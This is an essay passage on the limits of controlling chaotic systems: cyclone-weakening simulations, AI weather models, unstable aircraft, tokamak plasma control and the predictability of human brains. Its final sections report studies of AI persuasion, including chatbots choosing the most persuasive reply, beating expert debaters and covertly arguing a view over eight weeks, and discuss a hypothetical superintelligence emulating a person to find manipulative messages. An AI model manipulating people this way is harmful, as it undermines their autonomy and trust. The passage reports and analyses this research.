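Sawada and colleagues simulated a cyclone in a square 2,000 km wide, divided into boxes 5 km across. They made 101 versions that differed slightly in their initial humidity, chose one at random to represent the real storm, and gave the controller the other 100. After the storm had developed, the controller had 72 hours to weaken it by raising its central pressure from about 955 hPa to 960 hPa. It could act only by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the eye.

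Without restrictions, the controller dried almost the whole area around the storm. Sawada and colleagues therefore added a cutoff between 0 and 1, which cancelled all changes that were weak relative to the strongest one. The interventions shrank to small patches about 250 km from the storm's centre, and these patches gradually moved anticlockwise around it. Less moisture reached the eyewall, so its clouds released less heat and the winds weakened.

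The storm weakened by a similar amount at every cutoff from 0 to 0.925, though it responded more slowly at the higher cutoffs. At 0.95 the interventions became too sparse and the method failed. According to a University of Tokyo (2026) press release on the published study, central pressure rose by about 3 hPa and maximum wind fell by about 5 metres per second. That drop in wind speed is less than the width of any category on the standard hurricane scale, but the controller's target was a pressure rise of only 5 hPa, and it eased off as the pressure came close to that target.

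The treated area could be smaller than 1,000 km² at any one time. An earlier study found that weakening cyclones by cooling the sea would require cooling about 100,000 km², and called the idea futile. The difference is smaller over the whole experiment because the patches moved. If 72 patches of 1,000 km² never overlapped, they would cover 72,000 km².

The result also comes from a single simulated storm, and Sawada and colleagues leave measuring the method's success rate to later work. Their controller used an imperfect estimate of the storm's state, but it forecast with the same model that generated the storm. A real controller's model would also contain errors in how it represents storms.

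### What a real storm would require

The simulated controller received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point in each direction, or about a million places, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. No existing network can observe the inside of a cyclone in such detail.

The intervention was also large. Sawada and colleagues describe removing about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, equivalent to stopping 25 to 50 per cent of the evaporation from the sea below. According to the University of Tokyo, this was less than 1 per cent of the original water vapour. Over 1,000 km², that air weighs about 575 million tonnes, so the controller would have to remove some 290,000 tonnes of water in an hour. This is closer to cutting off part of the storm's fuel than to making a tiny change and letting chaos amplify it.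 One possibility is to coat the sea with a thin film that slows evaporation. Such films have cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work under a cyclone or what they would do to marine life.

The crew would have to repeat this somewhere else an hour later. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would be difficult, and suggest that future versions of the method limit the distance between consecutive interventions.

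Even with the right equipment, control would not last. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that nobody could make the whole atmosphere follow a chosen path, because that would take interventions almost everywhere. Someone who controls only one region has to deal with errors that flow in from outside, where they grow unchecked. Here an error is the difference between the actual weather and the weather the controller is aiming for. Sawada estimates how long the controller can keep the error in the region below its initial size:

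T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) e_in / (b e_out)]

The initial errors inside and outside the region are e_in and e_out. The controller shrinks errors inside at a rate γ, errors outside grow at a rate λ, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. As in the horizon formula, most improvements enter through a logarithm, so a controller that suppresses errors twice as fast gains at most 0.7 Lyapunov times.

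Sawada tested this on a two-dimensional relative of the turbulence model that Sapkota and San used. With actuators everywhere, in sufficient number and strength, the entire flow followed the chosen path. With only the actuators in a target region covering 1/256 of the area, the error there fell briefly, then grew again. Control lasted longer when the chosen path differed from the natural one mainly inside the region. Sawada concludes that a weather controller should aim for local changes and keep choosing new targets, because it can't hold the weather to any one path for long.

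Side effects would be hard to attribute. If a country weakened a typhoon and its neighbour flooded a month later, nobody could establish whether the flood would have happened anyway, because that would require a forecast reaching well beyond the prediction horizon. Miyoshi and Sun call for social, ethical and legal agreement before anyone intervenes in real weather. Von Neumann had already warned that climate control would tie every nation's affairs to every other's, and that the same knowledge could serve "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

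A superintelligence could probably find better interventions than these, and might invent cheaper ways to carry them out. It would still need detailed measurements from inside the storm and a way to act over hundreds of square kilometres at short notice. The obstacle is largely a lack of equipment rather than intelligence, and an AI would find it hard to build and use such equipment in secret.

### Searching with AI weather models

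Much of the recent research comes from Japan, where the government's Moonshot programme aims to make typhoons and heavy rain controllable by 2050. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) noted that nobody had yet controlled severe weather in the real world. Its method, which works only over short periods, cut rainfall from a simulated rain cloud by about 10 per cent everywhere it fell. *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control* (Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues, September 2026) still described steering extreme weather as far from operational practice.

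Physics-based simulations are slow, so some researchers now use AI weather models to look for interventions. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) uses GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that refines random noise into a forecast for 12 hours later in about 20 steps. At each step except the last, the method nudges the emerging forecast towards a state that would lead to less rain in a chosen area over the following 12 hours. The intervention is the difference between the nudged forecast and the ordinary one, and finding it took 8.4 seconds.

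They tried this on all 219 cases of extreme rainfall in their 2022 data. Rainfall in the target area fell by an average of 31 to 85 per cent, depending on how strongly they nudged the model. Some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, which is physically plausible but would be a problem for the people living there. For comparison, they used a method designed to make weather models produce wrong forecasts. It removed 95 per cent of the rain, but in some cases the rain disappeared from the forecast without falling anywhere else.

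Ueyama and colleagues changed only temperature and wind. They left humidity unchanged because evaporation over the open ocean replaces moisture too quickly for an intervention to reduce it. If they are right, the same objection applies to removing vapour from around a cyclone, unless a film on the water can slow evaporation.

These results depend on how well AI models represent the effects of small disturbances. Many such models lack the butterfly effect, which is strongest in storms and heavy rain, where Ueyama and colleagues want to intervene. A model without it could fail to show that a small nudge would work. It could also make an intervention look more dependable than it is, because small errors that would spoil the plan grow too slowly in the model.

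AI models do respond strongly to some disturbances. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a search for the changes that would most affect five-day cyclone forecasts in the AI model FuXi. The changes found grew rapidly and lay mainly in large features such as mid-latitude waves and neighbouring cyclones. AI models may therefore be a reasonable guide to which large patterns matter to a storm, while still predicting poorly what a small push inside a cloud would do.

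The search may also find changes that work only because of errors in the model. When Vonich and Hakim optimised starting states for GraphCast, much of the benefit disappeared in another AI model. Ueyama and colleagues ran a similar check by using GraphCast to test interventions found with GenCast. In the examples they show, rainfall decreased clearly in India and Brazil but only partly in Japan, where a typhoon was causing the rain. However, GraphCast may share GenCast's weaknesses, since both were trained on past weather data.

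A physics-based model would be a better test, which Ueyama and colleagues leave for future work. They warn that it would not be straightforward, because a disturbance out of balance with the surrounding air may quickly die away in such a model. But an intervention that died away for that reason would probably fail in the real atmosphere too.

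## Aircraft and fusion reactors: keeping unstable machines within limits

Engineers can design a machine to be easier to steer, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. They choose its sensors, its actuators and how it behaves without active control. They rarely try to predict its exact path. The designers of an airliner can't predict how its wings will flex in turbulence on a particular flight, but they know how far the wings can bend without breaking, and they tell pilots which speeds to avoid.

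### Bounds instead of forecasts

Engineers have several ways to keep a machine within bounds. Damping drains energy from unwanted motion, as a car's shock absorbers do after a pothole. A safety factor provides spare strength, and aircraft structures usually have to withstand one and a half times the largest load that designers expect in service. An operating envelope is the range of speeds, temperatures or other conditions in which engineers have shown that the machine behaves well. Feedback keeps the machine inside the envelope, and an automatic shutdown stops it if it nears the edge. Shutdown helps only if stopping is safe, as it is for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight.

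Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will stay inside an invariant set, like the one Knill found for Lorenz's equations. More often, they rely on calculation, testing and safety margins.

A machine is easiest to keep within limits if it returns to its normal state by itself, but designers sometimes give this up for better performance. In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explains why some aircraft are unstable by design. In a stable aircraft, the lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so if the nose rises, the extra lift pushes it back down. But the tail must also press down to keep the aircraft level, which wastes lift. Moving the lift forward removes this waste, but makes any movement of the nose grow.

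Such an aircraft is unstable but not chaotic, because nothing folds its motion back into a bounded region. It goes out of control unless something corrects it.

### How quickly a controller must react

Suppose x is a machine's distance from its desired state, and x grows at a rate p when nobody intervenes. A simple controller pushes back in proportion to x, but each push takes effect only after a delay τ:

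x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The gain k sets the strength of the push. It must be greater than p, or the push is too weak to stop the growth. But a strong push based on an old measurement overshoots, and if k is too large, each overshoot is bigger than the last. At the upper limit on k, the machine swings steadily at some frequency ω, which requires

k cos ωτ = p and k sin ωτ = ω

Dividing one equation by the other gives pτ = ωτ / tan ωτ. The right-hand side is less than 1 for the relevant angles, which lie between zero and a quarter turn. As pτ approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls until it meets the lower one. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no gain can stabilize the system once the delay reaches 1/p, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e.

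For an instability that grows at 100 per second, the deadline is therefore 10 milliseconds. The controller also becomes harder to tune as the deadline approaches:

| Delay | Gains that stabilise the machine (per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 to about 1,500 |
| 5 ms | 100 to about 250 |
| 9 ms | 100 to about 117 |
| 10 ms or more | none |

A more sophisticated controller can succeed even if it misses this deadline. Kunisch and Rodrigues's own method predicts where the system will be when the push arrives and bases the push on that prediction. In theory this can overcome any known delay, but measurement errors keep growing while the push is on its way. At a growth rate of 100 per second, they grow 2.7-fold in 10 milliseconds, about 150-fold in 50 and 22,000-fold in 100.

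The controller also has to know the delay. Suppose a linear controller with fixed settings must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a single instability of this kind, Middleton and Miller (2007) prove in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that the maximum can't exceed 2/p, or 20 milliseconds in this example. They add that a controller close to that bound may tolerate other errors poorly. Controllers whose settings vary over time can exceed the bound in theory.

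### Bode's integral and the X-29

The X-29 was an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but this made it much more unstable at subsonic speeds, where errors could double in about 0.12 seconds (a growth rate of 6 per second). Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on a palm. The tilt of a stick of length L grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a short enough stick falls faster than a person can react.

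A computer can react fast enough, but feedback that suppresses some disturbances makes the aircraft more sensitive to others. Engineers measure this with the sensitivity S(ω), the error that a disturbance of frequency ω causes with feedback, divided by the error it would cause without. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. For a machine with one instability of growth rate p, Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, is

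∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp, taken over all frequencies from zero up

For a stable machine the total is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps, so improvement at some frequencies means worse performance at others. For an unstable machine the total is positive, so the worsening has to outweigh the improvement. This holds for every stabilising linear controller whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt", because a designer who digs a hole in one place has to pile up the dirt somewhere else.

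In principle the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an endless range of frequencies that nobody would notice. In practice hardware responds reliably only up to some frequency Ωₐ, which Stein calls the available bandwidth and puts at 40 radians per second for the X-29. He assumed that S rises steadily up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second, stays at a constant level M up to Ωₐ, and is 1 beyond that. The integral then becomes

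Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, so M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

With p = 6, M is about 1.73 (Stein gives roughly 1.75). Feedback therefore makes disturbances between 3 and 40 radians per second about 75 per cent worse. In a stable aircraft with the same hardware, it would make them 8 per cent worse.

High sensitivity leaves little room for mistakes in the designers' model. Engineers measure that room with two margins. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker than expected the response can be before control fails, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. American military standards required a gain margin of a factor of two (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Stein's best design reached a phase margin of only 35 degrees. In a detailed model of the aircraft at Mach 0.9, about 43 milliseconds of extra delay would use up that margin.

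Several teams worked on the controller with the most advanced design methods of the time, and none met the standard. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* quotes Stein recalling that the teams "argued for years" about what the others were doing wrong. Officials eventually relaxed the requirement, and the X-29 completed 374 test flights without an accident. By Stein's formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required about twice the available bandwidth. This is a skill ceiling in the sense used by AI Impacts, because a superintelligence designing a linear controller for the same hardware would face the same limit.

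That ceiling is harder to calculate than Stein suggested. Grauer, a NASA engineer, confirmed Stein's figure of 40 radians per second but not his explanation for it. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computer. Grauer found that the main cause was the actuators, and that a well-chosen control law had already raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. Grauer also applied Stein's method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. The results suggested that the aircraft would struggle to meet the usual standards, but direct calculation gave acceptable margins. Grauer concludes that the method is useful for understanding the trade-off but too imprecise for design.

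### The Gripen crashes

Bode's integral assumes that the actuators can deliver whatever the controller requires. If an uncorrected error grows exponentially at rate p and the strongest possible push is U, an error larger than U/p grows faster than any push can reduce it. Feedback can therefore stabilize an unstable machine only within a limited region, and a large enough gust or command can push the machine out of it.

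Limits on a control surface's speed cause similar trouble, because a surface that can't move as fast as the computer commands adds delay when the aircraft can least tolerate it. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with such a limit. After small commands, the aircraft overshot by about 100 per cent and then settled. Once the control surface reached its top speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

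The Swedish company Saab had this problem with the JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29. On 2 February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The cause was a growing oscillation in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws and tested them again, but in August 1993 a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

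Stein had warned in 1989, after the first crash, that there was a limit to how much new software could help. Designers can allow for slow actuators by assuming less available bandwidth, but Bode's integral implies that the aircraft will then be more sensitive to disturbances.

### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

Designers can also run into trouble by trusting their model too much. A standard method called LQG control uses a linear model of the machine and the statistics of the disturbances and sensor noise to calculate the controller with the lowest average combined penalty for errors and control effort. In this controller, an estimator works out the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator uses that estimate to choose the push. Engineers knew that the regulator, when given perfect measurements, always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and a gain margin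 of at least 6 decibels. They didn't know whether any such guarantee still held with the estimator added.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question, and the whole abstract reads "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two variables. Let m be the real strength of the controller's push divided by the strength in the model, so m is 1 if the model is right. The machine can be stable only if

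m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here q is how heavily the designer penalises errors, and σ is the strength of the expected disturbances. If both are 1, the machine becomes unstable when the push is 6 per cent stronger than expected. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. Demanding tighter control and expecting larger disturbances can make this margin arbitrarily small, even though both might sound cautious.

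Doyle showed that an optimal controller can be fragile, not that every one is. He advises checking each design's margins and perhaps accepting a less accurate estimator to gain robustness. The same concern applies to any plan optimised inside a model, such as Vonich and Hakim's starting states for GraphCast.

### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce power from nuclear fusion. The plasma is turbulent, and operators control a few overall quantities, such as its position, shape and energy, without trying to predict each eddy.

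As with aircraft, better performance brings instability. A plasma stretched vertically holds its heat better, but if it drifts up or down, the drift grows exponentially and can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that puts large forces on the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of 251 recent runs on a Chinese machine ended in disruptions, and that vertical drift caused 77 per cent of these. The paper also cites a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where the disruption rate fell from about 15 per cent to below 4 per cent over a decade because the operators improved their operating scenarios, in effect finding a safer envelope.

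Most tokamaks still control vertical position with a method called PID, which pushes in proportion to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. Since 2022 researchers have also tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

In the first well-known experiment, on the Swiss tokamak TCV, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it on the real machine without further training. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the network turned raw magnetic measurements directly into commands. It adjusted 19 coils 10,000 times a second and produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the chamber at once.

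In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on DIII-D, an American tokamak, to avoid tearing instabilities instead of correcting them. These instabilities break up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma. The team trained one network on earlier runs to estimate the risk of tearing, and a second to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape to keep that risk below a chosen threshold. In experiments, the controller kept the risk low while maintaining good performance.

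### Plasma control in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Xing and colleagues trained a network to hold the plasma at the right height on EXL-50U. The network receives the plasma's vertical position and sets the voltage on one coil. In more than ten real runs, it typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target. A conventional PID controller was about as accurate but used more voltage. The network ran only for preset periods, such as 200 milliseconds in one run, before the ordinary system resumed control. The results show that the learned controller works on a real machine, but not yet that it prevents disruptions.

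In a milder version of Doyle's problem, they designed an optimal controller from a model of one simulated run and tested it on another. The plasma stayed off target, with a total error about 14 times that under PID. Adding a running total of past errors, a simple part of a PID controller, cut the error to a tenth of that. The learned controller by itself did about half as well as PID, but with the same addition it did more than twice as well as PID.

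Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have tested a system called PACMAN in five experiments on a real machine. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that the system leaves split-second decisions to AI while people choose the goals. *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (Kowal, 2026) adds that PACMAN makes a decision every 20 milliseconds, and that in one experiment it detected signs of a dangerous instability about 200 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma in time. With a 20-millisecond delay, proportional feedback could not stop an instability with a growth rate above 50 per second. But a 200-millisecond warning leaves time for about ten decisions, so PACMAN can move the plasma to safer conditions before the fast growth begins.

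Other researchers are preparing controllers for machines that people have little or no experience of running. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, simulated a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. They trained one network to control the plasma's stored energy and the twist of its magnetic field by adjusting the current, the heating and the plasma's shape. It brought both within 5 per cent of their targets in 85 of 100 tests. When the researchers changed the simulated physics in two ways without retraining the network, the typical error was still only about 4 to 5 per cent. The network had learned to respond to measurements instead of memorising settings, so it still worked when the plasma behaved differently than in training. However, the simulation left out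 the delays of real actuators, and the results come from a single training run.

### When designing for predictability fails

Engineers first need to know how the machine can fail. They often protect against broken parts by duplicating them. If three computers fail independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given hour, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. The Gripen carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups. These gave no protection in 1989 because, according to press reports that Stein cites, no hardware had malfunctioned. Identical computers running the same faulty control law will all issue the same wrong command. Airbus reduced this risk in its A320 airliner by using two brands of processor and having separate teams write the software in different languages.

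The sensors must be accurate as well as fast. In a simulation with a target energy of 270 megajoules, Choi and colleagues added 50 megajoules to the energy reading. The controller brought the reading back to about 273, which left the true energy at about 223. A feedback controller acts on its sensor readings, so a biased sensor can make it hold a machine steadily in the wrong state. This controller had no second measurement to expose the error.

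The actuators need enough force and speed in reserve, because no control law can make up for an actuator that is already at its limit. Most of the failures in Choi and colleagues' 100 tests happened when the current and the heating were already at their maximum.

Testing must include the conditions in which the machine is likely to fail. Saab retested the Gripen after its first crash and still missed the conditions that caused the second. Tests with small disturbances reveal little about saturation, because an aircraft can respond well until its actuators reach their limits. Tests on real tokamaks are expensive when a failure can damage the machine, which is one reason researchers do so much work in simulation.

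Finally, the machine must stay within the conditions its designers assumed. Stein's main example is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in April 1986. At low power, more steam in its core strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At its normal output of 3,200 megawatts, other effects outweighed this and kept the reactor stable, so the rules forbade running it for long below 700 megawatts.

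On the night of the accident, the operators were preparing an electrical test at the edge of this range. They failed to switch on the automatic power control during a changeover of detectors, and the output fell to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by pulling out control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Soon only six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits that might have interrupted the test.

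When the test began, steam built up and the control system inserted all its available rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. Investigators later found that the rods' graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core. Power rose to an estimated 300,000 megawatts, about 100 times the reactor's capacity.

The instability was slow compared with an aircraft's. Stein estimates that it grew at 1.5 to 2 per second, about as fast as a ten-foot pole tips over, and most people can balance such a pole. He argues that an automatic shutdown system that the operators could not disable could still have saved the reactor shortly before the test began. The designers knew enough to prohibit operation at low power, but they relied on written rules instead of equipment to enforce the limit.

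## Predicting and persuading individual people

Anyone who wants to steer a person has to work with the brain that person already has, whereas engineers can choose an aircraft's sensors and actuators. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that human brains are partly chaotic, so even a superintelligence could not reliably predict some of what a particular person will do. They infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI assume. The evidence for chaos in neurons is fairly good, but the inference about manipulation is weaker because AI systems have already changed many people's opinions without simulating anyone's brain.

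### Chaos in neurons and brains

Some of the best evidence on single neurons comes from a squid nerve fibre that is unusually easy to study because it is about half a millimetre thick. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to derive four-variable equations for a patch of the cell's membrane. Depending on the conditions, the equations produce steady, regular or chaotic behaviour, and experiments on the fibre show similar patterns. Some of those experiments stimulated the fibre in ways unlike anything in a living squid, but AI Impacts also cites signs of chaos in sea slug and lobster neurons, and thinks neurons can be chaotic in realistic conditions.

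Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In one group of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 7 to 14 milliseconds. In other experiments, chaotic neurons became regular once they were connected to a network.

The eye can switch from regular to chaotic responses as a light flashes faster. If the light flashes slowly, the neurons in a salamander or human retina respond to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 it becomes chaotic, and people say that the light flickers.

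In rabbits, the part of the brain that first processes smells normally fires chaotically. When a rabbit detects a smell it has learned, the firing settles into a regular cycle, with a different cycle for each smell. These cycles seem to be unstable periodic orbits, like the ones physicists stabilize to control chaotic systems in the laboratory.

It is harder to tell whether whole brains are chaotic, because each electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and certain kinds of noise produce the same signs in the recordings as chaos does. The clearest case of chaos is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty about the brain's activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

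AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. If uncertainty doubles every half-second and the copy starts with an error of one part in a million, the error needs 20 doublings, or ten seconds, to span the whole range of behaviour. This is still too short to be much help in predicting a person's thoughts, and making the copy a thousand times more exact would add only five seconds. The doubling time is also an estimate from seizures, so it may be wrong for ordinary thought.

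People are still predictable in many ways. *A week in the life of the human brain* (Wang) describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people, made over 3 to 12 days while they socialised, slept and used digital devices. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted their behaviour, with bursts of rapid, chaotic fluctuation when they changed what they were doing. Someone who has just sat down to dinner will probably still be eating in five minutes, whatever each neuron does. AI Impacts accepts this and claims only that some aspects of behaviour are inherently unpredictable.

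### Can a computer emulate a brain?

Whole brain emulation would simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The designers could leave out everything below a certain scale if the finer activity averaged out. Computer chips have such a scale, because engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 however the atoms inside it move.

AI Impacts suspects that parts of the brain have no such scale. If a neuron amplifies small differences among its proteins, a simulation must include the proteins, and if a protein amplifies the motion of its atoms, the simulation must include the atoms too. Estimates of the computing needed range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a model at the level of neurons, and reach 10⁴³ for one that follows the random motion of molecules.

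Nobody has shown that an unbroken chain of amplification runs from atoms to behaviour, and AI Impacts says this would be hard to do. Even if the chain exists, an emulation that diverges from the original could still be good. Two diverging runs of a weather model can both produce realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated person might order soup when the original orders salad, and their friends might find both choices in character. AI Impacts allows that a computer might produce typical human behaviour in this way, but warns that the range of typical behaviour could itself change unpredictably.

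Heninger and Johnson also suggest that some human abilities may depend on chaos, which could make them hard to reproduce on a computer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of their work. He argued that brains solve hard problems by running algorithms that find regularities in the world. Such an algorithm can't rely on the particular outcome of a chaotic process, because nobody can know in advance whether it will be useful. At most, the algorithm can use chaos as a source of variety, and a random number generator would work equally well.

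Heninger replied that neurons may differ from bits as fundamentally as the components of a quantum computer do, so an ordinary computer with a random number generator might be a poor substitute for them. Byrnes answered that this would matter only if intelligence required some specific calculation that neurons do far faster than chips, and he saw no reason to expect that it does.

Later research does little to settle the argument. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which chaos may help the brain estimate probabilities, such as where an object is likely to be. If chaos does this by generating varied guesses, a random number generator could replace it. The rabbit's memory for smells fits Byrnes's argument less well, because there the chaos seems to contain the stored cycles as well as supplying variety. But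 a computer can store information about smells in ordinary memory. Byrnes seems right that chaos is not much of an obstacle to building intelligent machines, though he agreed with Heninger that it prevents anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

AI Impacts imagines a superintelligence that emulates a person, tries many messages on the emulation, and then sends the real person the one that worked best. This method fails if the emulation soon diverges from the person. AI Impacts also thinks it less likely that a specially designed image or text could trigger an exact response. It suggests using the most effective brainwashing in history to test the idea that people are hard to manipulate, but did not do so itself.

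A much cruder version of the same method already works. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way moved people's opinions an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with open-source models, but only about 0.6 points with commercial ones.

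The predictor relied on learned statistics about which replies tend to work, not on a model of anyone's neurons. The chatbot also received the person's answer before choosing its next reply, so each prediction had to cover only a small part of the conversation.

### How far AI persuasion goes

These tests were part of the largest study of AI persuasion at the time, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the view the AI was defending, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

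Larger models were generally more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the gain at about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Two versions of the same OpenAI model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it could become.

AI can also beat expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In written conversation, the skill ceiling for manipulation is evidently higher than elite debaters can reach, although AI Impacts had guessed it might be fairly low.

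The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took part again 5 to 10 months later.

AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the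 cause.

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. Similarly, Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in a study of voters knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, over eight weeks whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

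The hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely detectable. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, and it shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason was a lack of opportunity. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. But this does not fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. People in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

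### Averages and individuals

These experiments show that AI can shift a group's average. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Researchers can't directly measure the effect on one person, because the same person can't both have the conversation and not have it. In the contest with human persuaders, 48 per cent of those who at first opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, but a manipulator couldn't use that figure to predict whether a particular opponent would be among them.

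Experiments on personalisation are the closest test of influence over chosen individuals. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point. Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

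Personalisation may matter more over a longer relationship, but the only evidence here covers five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships once a day. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it changed mainly because of repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information about themselves.

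The gains from personalisation may have been small because the AI knew too little about each person, or because the same arguments worked best on almost everyone, so they should not be treated as evidence of chaos. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) explains that personalisation can't help unless people respond differently, but that different responses are not enough. Suppose one message moves younger people by 20 points and older people by 5, while another moves them by 15 and 2 respectively. The two groups respond very differently, but the first message is better for both, so tailoring the message to each group would not help.

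### Controlling one person or influencing many

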